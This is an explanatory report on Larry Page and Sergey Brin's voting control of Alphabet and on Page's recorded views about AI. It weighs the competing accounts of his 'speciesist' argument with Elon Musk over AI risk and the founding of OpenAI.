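# Larry Page and Sergey Brin on AI risk, and Brin's return to work on Gemini

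## Who are Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and what control do they have over Alphabet?

Larry Page and Sergey Brin are computer scientists who founded the search company Google in September 1998. Since 2015 Google has belonged to a parent company, Alphabet, which Page and Brin ran until December 2019. They still sit on Alphabet's board and together hold slightly more than half of its votes. Google is one of the few companies that build the most capable AI systems, so its founders' views on the dangers of AI matter to people outside the company. Their influence inside it depends partly on their positions and votes.

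### The founders and the people who run Google's AI

Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) is the fullest record of who Page and Brin are and what control they have over the company. A proxy statement is the document an American company sends its shareholders before their yearly vote. It covers who is standing for the board, who owns the votes and what the executives earn.

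Page, who was 53 in April 2026, was Google's chief executive until July 2001, ran its products for the next ten years, and became chief executive again in April 2011. In October 2015 he became chief executive of Alphabet. Brin, a few months younger, began as Google's president and chairman. He was its president of technology from 2001 to 2011, then president of Google, and from October 2015 president of Alphabet. Both men gave up their Alphabet posts in December 2019. Sundar Pichai, who joined Google in 2004 and had been its chief executive since 2015, then also became chief executive of Alphabet. He still holds both jobs.

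Page and Brin both remain directors, as they have been since 1998, and Alphabet still counts them as employees, each on a salary of $1 a year. Page chairs the board's Executive Committee, whose other members are Brin and Pichai, but the committee did not meet in 2025. Neither founder can sit on the committees that handle audit, risk, pay and nominations, because those admit only independent directors.

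Brin's position is odder than Page's because he has gone back to working on Google's AI but has no executive title. Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026) describes him motivating staff there. In April 2026, Alphabet listed five executive officers (Pichai, the finance chief, the chief investment officer, the chief business officer and the top lawyer), but not Brin. It would be a mistake to read much into his absence, because the list also left out the man who was then running Google's main AI laboratory.

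That laboratory is Google DeepMind, which Google formed in 2023 by merging its in-house research group, Google Brain, with DeepMind, a company it had bought. The laboratory's main product is Gemini, a family of AI models and the assistant that runs on them. Its new head, Demis Hassabis, told staff at the time of the merger that the two teams had laid much of the groundwork of the AI industry (Google DeepMind, 2023). According to ANI's *Alphabet reshuffles AI leadership; appoints Demis Hassabis as Chief Scientist*, Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and in August 2026 handed over the daily running of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. His successor is Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the laboratory's chief technology officer. 9to5Google (2026) reported that Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini's development, the research on frontier models and the Gemini app, and reports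 to Pichai.

### How the votes work

Alphabet has three classes of shares. A Class A share carries one vote, a Class B share carries ten, and a Class C share carries none. Investors can buy Class A and Class C shares on the stock market. The owner of a Class B share can convert it into a Class A share at any time, and Alphabet (2026) explained in the prospectus for a share offering that it converts automatically when the owner sells or transfers it. Investors therefore cannot buy a founder's extra votes.

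The Class A and Class B counts below come from the proxy statement and are as of 6 April 2026. The Class C count comes from Alphabet's quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), and is as of 22 April.

| Class | Shares | Votes per share | Total votes | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,823,665,113 | 1 | 5,823,665,113 | 41.1% |
| B | 835,779,041 | 10 | 8,357,790,410 | 58.9% |
| C | about 5,456 million | 0 | 0 | 0% |

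Alphabet's shares carry 14,181,455,523 votes in total. Page has 389,051,160 Class B shares and no Class A shares, which gives him 3,890,511,600 votes, or 27.4%. Brin has 358,939,978 Class B shares and 37,469 Class A shares, which gives him 3,589,437,249 votes, or 25.3%. Together they have 52.7% of the votes.

The ten votes attached to each Class B share give Brin far more voting power than an ordinary investor with a similar number of shares. BlackRock, the asset manager, reported owning 356,934,964 Class A shares in its most recent filing, from February 2024, almost exactly as many shares as Brin has. Alphabet puts BlackRock's voting power at 2.5%, a tenth of Brin's.

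The founders' share of Alphabet's value is far smaller than their share of its votes. Alphabet had about 12,116 million shares across all three classes in April 2026. The founders' Class A and Class B shares make up 748 million of these, or 6.2% of the company's value if every share is worth the same. The true figure is probably higher, because the ownership table in the proxy statement leaves out Class C shares and the founders may well have some. Even if each man owned one Class C share for every voting share, the pair would own only about 12% of the company.

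Class C shares also help the founders keep their majority. Alphabet pays its staff largely in Class C stock, so it can give them a large stake in the company without giving them votes. Selling new Class A shares does reduce the founders' share of the votes, but slowly. After the 2026 offering, Alphabet put the Class B shares at 58.83% of the votes, about 0.1 percentage points less than in April.

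The founders could lose their majority by selling shares. When they sell a Class B share, they lose ten votes and the buyer gets one, so the total falls by nine. On the April figures, they would fall below half of the votes after selling roughly 71 million Class B shares, a little under a tenth of what they hold, so a big sale by either man would end the majority.

Page and Brin hold this majority jointly, and neither controls Alphabet alone. If they disagreed and every shareholder voted, Page would need about 48% of the other shareholders' votes to win, and Brin about 52%. A claim that Brin can use his votes to impose his views on Alphabet therefore needs some evidence that Page would vote with him.

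### What a majority of votes decides

Shareholders elect all ten directors every year, by majority vote, and can remove a director with or without cause. They also vote on the auditor, the plan for paying staff in stock, and shareholder proposals. The founders win all of these votes if they vote together. Their share of the votes present at a meeting is higher than 52.7%, because not all shares are represented. About 12.95 billion votes were present at the meeting of 5 June 2026, and the founders' 7.48 billion would be 58% of those.

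The results in Alphabet's *2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders* (2026) can be used to work out where the founders' votes mattered. Alphabet does not publish how each shareholder voted, so this calculation assumes that both founders voted all their shares as the board recommended. On that assumption, their votes did not change the outcome of any director's election. The chair, John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford University, drew the most votes against, 1.83 billion, but would still have had about 3.04 billion in favor without the founders' votes. The other nine directors would have won more easily.

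One proposal would have passed without the founders' votes. It asked for equal shareholder voting, which would end their advantage. The board opposed it, arguing that the present structure had given the company stability and the flexibility to compete, and that independent directors kept management accountable. The proposal lost, with 3.85 billion votes for and 8.50 billion against. Excluding the founders' votes, the count was 3.85 billion for and 1.02 billion against, or about 79% in favour.

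Even without that assumption, at least 1.80 billion of the votes against equal voting must have come from Page, Brin or both, because all the other shareholders together have only 6.70 billion votes. The other nine shareholder proposals, several of them about AI, would have failed without the founders too. The only result that the founders' majority reversed in 2026 was the vote on equal voting, which would end that majority.

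Shareholders don't vote on many of the decisions that matter for AI. None of the fourteen items on the June ballot covered whether Google should release a model, how long it should test one first, or which requests Gemini should refuse. Management makes those decisions. Shareholders elect the board, the board appoints the executive officers, and Kavukcuoglu answers to Pichai. If Page and Brin wanted to stop a release using only their votes, they would have to replace directors until the board was willing to overrule Pichai or dismiss him. Their votes are useless for settling narrower questions, such as whether a chatbot is too cautious.

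The formal chain of control probably understates the founders' power. Seven of the ten directors are independent under the stock exchange's rules, which concern a director's jobs and business dealings with the company. But the founders have a majority of the votes that elect even these directors, and the board can dismiss Pichai. Managers are likely to have this in mind when a founder gives an opinion in a meeting. Measuring that influence requires evidence of what the founders asked for and what Google then did, which a table of shareholdings doesn't provide.

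### Terms, and grades of evidence

Arguments about what the founders believe often refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) notes that the term has no universally agreed definition. When Hassabis said in August 2026 that AGI was "close at hand", a listener with a stricter definition could have agreed with him about what every existing system could do and still thought him wrong. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A system that did the work of a competent lawyer, accountant and programmer might count as AGI, but it would not be superintelligent.

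Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The second possibility matters because people could lose control for good without anyone dying. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu cited a similar worry about losing control as a reason to keep humans overseeing AI that improves itself.

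Most of what companies call AI safety or responsible AI concerns harms other than human extinction, such as misinformation, breaches of privacy or offensive answers. These harms can be serious. But an executive's wish for fewer chatbot filters doesn't show what they think about extinction, since someone who worries about extinction may still find the filters silly.

Company filings establish who holds which post and how many votes, but they provide little evidence of what Page and Brin believe. Evidence about their beliefs comes in four grades.

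The best evidence of a founder's views is his own recorded words, in an interview, a talk or a signed letter, because anyone can check the wording and the context. But people with a company to protect choose their public words carefully, and their jokes can look like serious beliefs in a transcript.

A leaked document, such as a memo to staff, comes next. It can show what a founder asks of employees when he isn't addressing the public. The reader has to trust that the document is genuine and that the published extracts don't leave out a sentence that changes the meaning.

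A named witness's account ranks below that. Other people can question the witness and ask what he stands to gain. Much of what the public knows about Page's views on AI comes from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, who fell out with Page and later founded AI companies that compete with Google.

Unnamed sources are the weakest grade of evidence. The reporter knows who they are, but the reader cannot tell a senior engineer who sat in the meeting from a rival with a grudge. Much of the reporting on Brin's influence over Gemini relies on such sources. This ranking is only a rule of thumb. Several unnamed employees who independently describe the same meeting to a careful reporter may deserve more belief than one named witness who is suing the company. Unnamed employees are usually better evidence of what a founder did at work than of what he privately believes.

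## What has Larry Page himself said about AI?

Larry Page spoke publicly about AI at least six times between 2000 and 2014. He said that Google was trying to build it and, in 2014, that it would take over much of people's work. None of his known remarks from these occasions mention existential risk. He has said almost nothing in public about AI since he stepped down from his post at Alphabet in 2019, so claims about what he thinks now come from other people.

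### AI as Google's goal

Fortune (2025) dates the earliest of these remarks to October 2000, when Google was two years old. An interviewer from the Academy of Achievement, an American educational nonprofit, asked Page what he saw himself doing in ten or twenty years. "Artificial intelligence would be the ultimate version of Google," he answered, according to the interview text in the Academy's *Larry Page*. He said a perfect search engine would understand everything on the web and exactly what the user wanted. Because almost everything is on the web, he reasoned, it could answer nearly any question, which would obviously make it AI. He said that Google was nowhere near this but could get closer step by step. He called the work "tremendously interesting from an intellectual standpoint" and didn't mention danger in his answer. Page had grown up around the subject, as his father was a professor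 of computer science and AI.

He repeated the idea in May 2002, while taking questions after a speech at Stanford. According to O'Reilly's *Artificial Intelligence*, he said Google would fulfill its mission only when its search engine was "AI-complete". Computer scientists call a problem AI-complete if solving it would mean solving AI as a whole.

In a February 2007 lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in San Francisco, Page predicted that AI would come from "a lot of computation" more than from clever algorithms. *Google Founder*, a listener's online post (jabo..., 2007), transcribes part of the video, and the blog post *Google and AI* (dmodha, 2007) quotes much the same words. Page said that human DNA is about 600 megabytes when compressed, smaller than Windows or Linux, and that this includes the instructions for starting up a brain. He reasoned that the brain's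 algorithms are therefore probably not very complicated, and that intelligence probably depends more on the overall amount of computation.

The argument is weaker than it sounds, because a short program can still be very hard to find, and DNA isn't all that goes into an adult mind. Later in the same online discussion, jabo... described culture as another kind of software, which a child receives through words. Page had a partial answer, because he expected Google's AI to draw on everything on the web, which holds a good deal of human culture.

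He also told the audience that some people at Google were "really trying to build artificial intelligence" on a large scale, that very few people were working on the problem, and that AI was not as far off as people thought. Someone who believes this has more reason than most to consider what could go wrong, but published accounts of the lecture don't mention Page discussing it. The Register's *Larry Page unweaves the rainbow his coloured balls* (2007) covered the hour-long session and mentioned his opinions on schools, transport and nuclear power. The questions it reported were about Google Earth and whether Page had come by public transport.

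At the TED conference in March 2014, Charlie Rose asked Page where DeepMind, which Google had bought by then, fitted into the company. In *Where's Google going next?*, Page (2014) traced the purchase back to search. Better search needed better speech recognition, which led Google into machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Google then ran its machine learning software on YouTube videos, and it learned to recognize cats without being told what a cat was. DeepMind had built a program that taught itself to play old video games using only the pixels on the screen, the controls and the score. Page said that the same program played all the games at a superhuman level. He was excited by how general it was, and asked the audience to imagine such intelligence applied to their schedules.

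DeepMind's program differed from the perfect search engine Page had described in 2000 because it chose actions to raise its score instead of answering questions. Many arguments about existential risk concern systems that pursue goals, because a capable one might do great harm while pursuing its goal. Neither Page nor Rose raised this. When Rose asked how advanced the technology was and how fast it was moving, Page described the state of the art but didn't offer a forecast.

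### AI and work

A few months later, Page and Brin gave a joint interview to Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who had nearly bought their search technology for another company in the 1990s. Lorenzetti (2014) reported in *Google's Larry Page* that the video went up on YouTube in early July. The transcript, Khosla Ventures' *Fireside Chat with Google Co-Founders Sergey Brin and Larry Page*, shows that Khosla asked both founders how far AI had come and what part it would play in future, and that Brin answered. Page joined in properly only when Khosla turned to machines taking over jobs, which Khosla called "a little bit scary", and wondered whether more than half might be replaced.

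Page was not surprised by the prospect. He said it had happened before, since 90% of people used to be farmers. He thought that providing what makes people happy, such as housing, security and opportunities for their children, takes very little of the world's resources and labor. He guessed less than 1%, but gave no basis for the figure.

Page was troubled that many people are unhappy when they have nothing to do. He argued that the work they now have matches their needs badly and that some of it destroys the environment for no good reason. "So I'm pretty worried," he said, adding that there would be no good outcome until people had figured this out. He was talking about pointless work, though out of context the remark could pass for a warning about AI. He proposed a shorter working week, an idea he got partly from the British businessman Richard Branson, who was urging employers to hire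 two part-time workers in place of one full-time worker. Brin doubted that the need for labor would shrink in the near term. Page replied that nothing guaranteed enough jobs for everyone, that a shortage could cause "other kinds of governance problems", and that nobody really knew the answer.

He was more definite in an interview with the *Financial Times* that October. Business Insider quoted him as saying that computers would do more and more jobs and that this would change how people think about work. "You can't wish it away," he said. SlashGear's *Larry Page* reported that he also thought the price of a comfortable life could fall a lot. Both outlets quoted his objection to the idea that people should "slavishly work" at something inefficient just to keep their jobs.

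Page did talk about unemployment as a harm that AI might do, but he thought that society could manage it by sharing out work and enjoying cheaper goods. His view that automation is inevitable could also serve his commercial interests, since he was selling it. The view doesn't show that he considered every consequence of AI inevitable, or that he would have accepted human extinction on the same grounds.

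### AI as a hazard

The TED and Khosla transcripts contain no statement from Page on existential risk. They are the best places to look for one, because both conversations ranged widely and took place soon after Google bought DeepMind. Nobody asked Page whether AI might become dangerous in itself, and he didn't bring it up. There may be a statement elsewhere, since Page also spoke at the Fortune Global Forum in November 2015, and he and Brin wrote public letters to shareholders. But his best-known supposed remark on the subject, that Musk was a "speciesist" for putting human survival first, comes from Musk's account, as Business Today makes clear.

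Page did talk about other dangers in 2014. At TED he called it "tremendously disappointing" that the American government had spied on people in secret, and said that democracy could not function without a public debate about surveillance. He was more afraid of too much caution about privacy than too little. He wanted researchers to be able to search everyone's anonymized medical records, and claimed that this would save 100,000 lives that year. A few months later he made the same proposal to Khosla, but said it would save 10,000 lives in the first year. He was plainly guessing, but both times he complained that fear and regulation were stopping people from getting the benefits of a technology.

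That habit of mind is some evidence of how he might approach AI safety. I would expect someone who talks like this to consider the benefits a delay would sacrifice before the harms it might prevent. But the comparison is limited, because the government can shut down a medical database that leaks and tighten the rules, whereas nobody can correct a mistake that has caused human extinction. Page may have been fully aware of this difference.

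Page came closest to discussing existential risk in a remark about Musk. Rose reminded him that he had once said he might leave his money to Musk rather than to a cause, because he was confident that Musk would change the future. Page agreed, and said that Musk's wish to go to Mars "to back up humanity" was a worthy goal. His point was about companies, which he thought could do as much good as charities and might deserve people's money as well as their time.

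Mint's later article *Tesla, SpaceX CEO Musk praises former friend Google co-founder Larry Page’s vision* attributes the line about confidence in Musk from this exchange to Page, although Rose said it. In Gulf News' *Larry Page once considered leaving his fortune to Elon Musk, investor recalls* (2026), the investor Steve Jurvetson recalls Page saying at a Google event that if a bus hit him that day, he should "leave it all" to Musk. Page probably did say something like this, since Jurvetson is a named witness and his story fits what Page accepted on stage. There is no sign that Page ever put it in a will.

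Page's praise for the Mars plan as a way to back up humanity suggests that in March 2014 he thought human survival was worth spending a fortune on. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that he didn't care about it at all. But this is only one phrase, and he was describing Musk's aim. He named no threat, and he could have supported a settlement on Mars while thinking that AI posed no danger or that digital minds would make worthy successors.

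### After 2019

Page was a reluctant speaker long before he left his post. In 2007, The Register called him the most reclusive of Google's three leaders. His health may have contributed. CNN's *Larry Page Fast Facts* (2026) notes a vocal cord condition that makes his voice hoarse and soft, and the Academy of Achievement says both cords were paralyzed by 2013. The condition can't be the whole explanation, because Page told Khosla in 2014 that he could do his job fine, and he could still have published his views in writing.

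Page has continued to work with AI in private. In March 2025 The Information reported that he had a new company, Dynatomics, which aimed to use large language models (AI systems trained on huge amounts of text) to design objects for manufacture. The Decoder's article *Google co-founder Larry Page launches Dynatomics, a new AI company for manufacturing* relies on two unnamed insiders, who described a small team of engineers under Chris Anderson. Anderson was previously chief technology officer of Kittyhawk, an electric aircraft company that Page backed.

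Better evidence that Dynatomics exists came in January 2026, when Mediafax's *Larry Page pleacă din California din cauza taxei pe avere*, drawing on documents seen by Business Insider, reported that the company had filed to move its registered headquarters from California to Texas. Mediafax dated the company's launch to 2023 and said that it used AI in making aircraft, a narrower purpose than the insiders had described. By either account, Page thought AI useful enough to start a company around it. But software that designs aircraft parts raises few of the questions that superintelligence does, so Dynatomics reveals little about his views on existential risk.

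A remark that spread online in November 2026 is even harder to use as evidence of his views. On the 4 November episode of the podcast *Invest Like the Best*, the host, Patrick O'Shaughnessy, said that someone had asked Page how much of the world's computing would eventually take place in space. Page reportedly answered "five nines", or 99.999%. Musk shared the clip and called the prediction accurate. IBTimes UK's *'This Is One of Them'* points out that O'Shaughnessy heard the story from someone else and gave no recording or date. It isn't clear whether Page meant all computing or only the computers that run AI.

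Small (2026), in *Larry Page Reportedly Gave This Two-Word Prediction About the Future of AI*, also treats the story as second-hand. Mint reports that O'Shaughnessy asked Page himself, which would make him a direct witness. Mint's version deserves less trust because the other two accounts agree and because the same article makes the implausible claim that Google invested $900 billion in SpaceX in 2015. Musk's endorsement doesn't make the story more reliable, since he wasn't reported to have heard the remark and has an interest in the prediction through SpaceX, which wants to build data centers in orbit.

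Page may well have said it. The prediction would fit his 2007 argument that AI needed enormous amounts of computation, and Google has sent AI chips into orbit to test them. But "five nines" is also an engineers' phrase for a service that almost never fails, so he may have been joking. Even if he meant it literally, he was predicting where the computers would be, not whether people would still control them.

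Page has said so little in public since 2019, on any subject, that he would probably have kept quiet about AI whether he feared it or welcomed digital succession. His silence since then is therefore almost no evidence for either view. It also does not confirm what Musk says about him, since people who dislike publicity often leave false stories uncorrected.

His silence in 2014 is slightly more informative. During about 23 minutes on the TED stage, Page brought up several worries of his own, but the dangers of AI were not among them. They were probably not foremost in his mind, although as a chief executive showing off a company he had just bought, he had an obvious reason to keep such worries to himself. When Rose asked him how far AI had got, Page's first example of the state of the art was "understanding cats on YouTube". AI has advanced a lot since then, so his views from that time should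 not be treated as his views today.

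## What happened between Page and Musk, and how reliable are the accounts?

Larry Page and Elon Musk were close friends for more than a decade. They argued for years about the dangers of AI and stopped speaking in 2015, after Musk helped hire one of Google's best researchers for a new rival, OpenAI. During one argument Page very probably called Musk a "speciesist", meaning someone who gives a being's interests less weight only because of its species or kind. Musk has also made the more serious claim, under oath, that Page said human extinction would be fine as long as AI survived. No known witness has backed up that claim.

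### From friendship to silence

Musk used to sleep at Page's house in Palo Alto when he was in Silicon Valley. Page told Ashlee Vance, for a 2015 biography of Musk, that he found it funny that Musk was "kind of homeless" and would email to ask if he could come over (quoted in *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI*, Thier, 2023).

Musk and Page began to discuss AI regularly after Musk met DeepMind's Demis Hassabis in 2012. Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, describes Hassabis's visit to Musk's rocket factory. Musk explained that a settlement on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a war or an asteroid destroyed civilization on Earth. Hassabis told him to add superintelligent machines to his list of threats. Musk thought silently for almost a minute, and then invested $5 million in DeepMind so that he could monitor it.

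A few weeks later, Musk described DeepMind to Page. Isaacson writes that from then on Musk brought up the dangers of AI almost obsessively in their late-night conversations, and that Page dismissed them.

At the end of 2013 Musk heard that Google planned to buy DeepMind. He and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, tried to raise money to stop the deal. At a party in Los Angeles they shut themselves in an upstairs closet and spent an hour on Skype trying to talk Hassabis out of selling. Musk told him that Page should not control the future of AI. Hassabis sold to Google anyway, and the deal became public in January 2014.

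Musk began holding dinners to discuss how to counter Google, and in May 2015 he took his worries to President Obama. That month Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed Musk to propose a new AI laboratory. The Decoder quotes Altman's argument that, if advanced AI was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

On 18 July 2015, Musk and Page argued about AI at Musk's birthday party in the Napa Valley while other guests gathered to listen. Page called Musk a speciesist. The date comes from *Life 3.0* by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark (2017), who was a guest.

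The two men were still in contact after that night. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), in the *New York Times*, reports that they met again on 14 August at SpaceX, for the first meeting of DeepMind's ethics board. Isaacson also places Page at the meeting, and says Musk came away thinking the board was worthless.

According to a court filing by OpenAI (2025), Musk, Altman, the engineer Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then one of Google's leading AI scientists, met for dinner in July 2015 and discussed whether a new laboratory could compete with DeepMind. OpenAI launched as a nonprofit in December 2015, with Musk as co-chair and Sutskever as chief scientist. Sutskever's salary was $1.9 million, plus a large starting bonus.

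Musk says this hire ended the friendship. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026), he testified that Page and Brin repeatedly tried to persuade Sutskever to stay at Google, and afterwards Page "refused to speak to me ever again". He had told Isaacson much the same three years earlier, saying Page felt betrayed and was angry with him for personally recruiting Sutskever.

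Musk's personal role in recruiting Sutskever is open to dispute. OpenAI described a smaller role for Musk in the early hiring, saying that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had made offers to the founding team by November 2015 and that Musk then met the prospective members to help persuade them. Both sides were trying to win a lawsuit when they gave these accounts. Page could have blamed Musk in either case, since Musk was OpenAI's most famous backer and had been a guest in Page's house.

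Metz and colleagues date the break a little earlier, soon after the July party. They report that Musk later called the insult "the last straw", so each man may have had his own reason for ending the friendship. Only Musk has explained Page's reason. Few outsiders seem to have noticed at first. In 2016 *Fortune* still included the pair in a list of business leaders who were surprisingly good friends.

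### The accounts compared

Musk has told the story many times, most recently as the first witness in his suit against OpenAI. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) covers his first day of testimony, 28 April 2026. The table compares that testimony with four earlier accounts, whose authors spell the insult differently.

| Account | Date and place of the argument | What Page reportedly said | Who the source is |
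|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark, 2017 | 18 July 2015, Musk's party in Napa | Digital life is the desirable next step in cosmic evolution; Musk is "specieist" | Tegmark, who was there |
| Musk to Tucker Carlson, April 2023 | Late nights at Page's house in Palo Alto, undated | He wants digital superintelligence as soon as possible; Musk is a "specist" | Musk |
| Isaacson, September 2023 | Musk's 2013 birthday party in Napa | Machines surpassing humans would be the next stage of evolution; Musk is a "specist" | Unnamed, probably Musk |
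| Metz and colleagues, December 2023 | Musk's 44th birthday party, Napa, July 2015 | Humans will merge with machines; Musk is a "specieist" | Unnamed; the reporters interviewed two guests |
| Musk's testimony, April 2026 | A meeting in 2015 | It would be fine if AI wiped out humans and survived; Musk is a "speciesist" | Musk, under oath |

Tegmark gives the best of these accounts. He and Page had dinner with their wives on the evening of the argument and discussed whether machines would have to be conscious, a question Page called a red herring. The debate with Musk began later, after cocktails, and ran into the early hours. Tegmark remembers Page arguing that life would have to take digital form to spread through the galaxy, and that things would almost certainly turn out well if people let digital minds be free. Page feared that "AI paranoia" would delay this future and that the military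 would take over AI.

Tegmark was not neutral, since he had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that promotes research on AI safety, and Musk had attended its conference in Puerto Rico six months before the party. But he had little reason to make Page look bad. He describes Page as thoughtful, friendly and eloquent, and says Page seemed outnumbered that night. He also published his account six years before Musk founded his own AI company. The account's main weakness is that Tegmark summarizes Page's position in his own words, including the label "digital utopianism", and quotes only one word of what Page said.

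In his 2023 interview with Tucker Carlson, then a Fox News host, Musk was vaguer, describing a series of conversations without giving a date. He was also more careful than he would later be in court, saying that "at least my perception was" that Page didn't take AI safety seriously enough. He cheerfully accepted the insult. Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* quotes him as saying, "Yeah, I'm fully a specist."

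In Thier's version of one quotation from this interview, Page hoped to "become" a digital god, but Thier added that word to Musk's sentence. Musk was almost certainly describing the machine that Page wanted to build, since wanting to be a god himself would be a much stranger ambition.

Isaacson gives more of Page's reasoning. Musk called human consciousness a precious flicker of light that people should not let go out. Page thought this sentimental and asked why consciousness in a machine would not be just as valuable. Isaacson doesn't claim to have been there. He quotes Hassabis directly about the visit to the rocket factory but does not quote Page, so his account of Page's view probably comes from Musk. It is also hard to reconcile with Tegmark's memory that Page considered machine consciousness irrelevant, although Page may have argued differently with Musk and Tegmark.

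The *New York Times* reporters interviewed more than 80 people, including two who had been at the party. They describe Page sitting by a fire pit and speaking in little more than a whisper because of his damaged vocal cords, while some of the 30 or so guests moved closer to hear. Only they report that Page expected humans to merge with machines. They also say he predicted that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and that the best would win.

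The reporters didn't name the two guests, and one could have been Tegmark, who had already written about the evening. The article uses his phrase "digital utopia" and his unusual spelling "specieist". The two guests may therefore include only one new witness.

Musk's testimony is the only account given under oath, and also the furthest in time from the events. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he traced OpenAI's founding to the discussion in which Page accused him of putting humanity's survival above AI's. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) called this an "oft-told story". People who tell an anecdote for years tend to remember their last telling of it, so even an honest witness can testify to words that nobody said.

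### A party in 2013 or 2015?

Isaacson dates the argument to 2013, but Tegmark and the *New York Times* date it to 2015. Business Insider India's *Larry Page accused Elon Musk of favoring human species* (2023) pointed out this conflict.

The evidence for 2015 is much better. Tegmark's account, published only two years later, gives an exact day and includes small details, such as Page ordering a children's book on the spot because Tegmark had recommended it. The *New York Times* article gives the same month and valley, and Musk told the court in 2026 that the conversation took place in 2015.

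Musk's *Complaint* (2024), which opened his first suit against OpenAI in a San Francisco court, also gives 2013 as the year of a "passionate exchange" with Page. But his lawyers seem to have taken the passage from Isaacson. They used Isaacson's phrases almost word for word, and even kept an odd hyphen from the online extract of his book. The complaint therefore adds no independent support for 2013. Musk has also now put forward both dates in court.

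Isaacson most likely described the 2015 party and got the year wrong, perhaps because Musk did. His story has the same setting, the same kind of party and the same accusation as the 2015 argument. Page and Musk could still have had two similar arguments, since they disagreed about AI for years. Tegmark says that Page made the accusation "at times", so he made it more than once that evening and may have made it on other occasions.

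The date matters because Musk and Isaacson both treat the argument as the cause of later events. Isaacson writes that Musk was "therefore" dismayed to hear that Google wanted DeepMind. If the argument took place in July 2015, it came a year and a half after Google bought DeepMind and can't have been Musk's reason for trying to prevent the purchase. Musk may well have had the earlier, private conversations in mind.

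Musk's claim about OpenAI has a similar problem. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'," he testified. But Altman had proposed the laboratory in May 2015, and by June, according to OpenAI, he and Musk were already discussing how much of its work to make public. An insult in July can't have started the project. The insult may have made Musk more determined, since he didn't ask for a larger role until that autumn, after meeting the people who had received job offers. His claim would make more sense if Page had insulted him in 2013, but then his testimony about the date would be wrong.

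### What Page probably said

Page very probably did call Musk a speciesist at a private party. Musk says so, Tegmark heard the remark, and the *New York Times* reporters had at least one other guest to ask. The claim therefore doesn't depend on Musk's honesty.

It is harder to know how seriously Page meant it. He had been drinking with friends and arguing for hours, and Metz and colleagues report that many of the guests were stunned but amused. Tegmark calls Page's defense of digital minds passionate, which suggests that Page believed it. The accounts also differ on what Page accused Musk of. In Tegmark's version, Page objected to treating a form of life as inferior for being made of silicon. Musk testified that Page objected to him caring more about humans than about AI. A person could think digital minds deserve consideration and still want humanity to survive.

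The evidence that Page expected humans to merge with machines is weaker, because it comes only from anonymous sources in the *New York Times* article. The claim is still believable, since the reporters were careful and the idea was common among technologists who were hopeful about AI. Tegmark doesn't mention it, but he was summarizing several hours of talk in a paragraph and could easily have left it out.

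If Page did say it, he may not have imagined a future without people quite as Musk describes. Someone who thinks that humans will merge with machines expects them to continue in some form. But the prediction that the best intelligence would win suggests that humans who didn't merge might lose. Musk can hardly object to merging as such, since on the same day that he testified about Page, he told the jury that his brain-chip company, Neuralink, aimed at safety through "AI-human symbiosis".

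The evidence that Page would accept human extinction is the weakest of all. Musk testified that when he asked, "What if AI wipes out all humans?", Page answered that this would be fine so long as AI survived. Musk is the only source for the exchange, and he gave this version almost eleven years after the party. Neither Tegmark nor the *New York Times* attributes anything so explicit to Page.

The story also seems to have become harsher over time. In Isaacson's version, Musk warns that AI might make humans irrelevant or extinct. Page asks why it would matter if machines surpassed people in intelligence or even consciousness, and says that this would be the next stage of evolution. Musk's lawyers left Page's question out of the 2024 complaint, so Page's remark about evolution directly follows the warning and he appears to be dismissing extinction itself. The lawyers also put part of the remark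 in quotation marks, although Isaacson had only paraphrased it. In 2026, Musk told a jury that Page had explicitly accepted the death of everyone.

The difference could be innocent, since Musk may always have remembered a blunter answer and Isaacson may have softened it. The later version would also be natural for Page if he held the views that Tegmark reports. Someone who thinks digital life is the desirable next step, and is tired of hearing the same objection at two in the morning, might well say that he could live with the worst case.

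But Tegmark's account also gives a reason for doubt. He remembers Musk asking Page why he was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. In that exchange, Page was denying that the disaster would happen, not saying he would welcome it. The difference matters a great deal when judging whether someone should control powerful AI, because new evidence can change the mind of someone who underestimates the risk, but not of someone who doesn't care about the outcome. Page may have held both views, but only his optimism was reported by a witness other than Musk.

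### Musk's interests, and Page's silence

Musk had a lot to gain from this story when he told it in court. He was suing OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft for more than $150 billion, claiming that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its founding purpose by turning a charity into a business. His case was stronger if he had created OpenAI as a safe alternative to a reckless Google, so he had an incentive to make Page's views sound bad.

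Musk was also starting a competing AI company when he told Carlson about Page. He had told Isaacson about his plans a month earlier, in March 2023. The company, xAI, competes with both OpenAI and Google, and Musk acknowledged at the trial that it is run for profit. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told the jury that the suit was "sour grapes" from a man who had lost a power struggle. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that OpenAI's side called the suit a tactic to slow down a rival, which Musk denied.

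OpenAI had an interest in making Musk look bad, but it could draw on his emails. Its 2025 filing quoted one that Sutskever sent him in 2017, during their talks about a for-profit company. Sutskever, whom Musk had hired away from Page, had much the same fear about Musk that Musk had about Page. He told Musk that the negotiation had shown how important "absolute control" was to him, and warned against a structure in which Musk could become a dictator.

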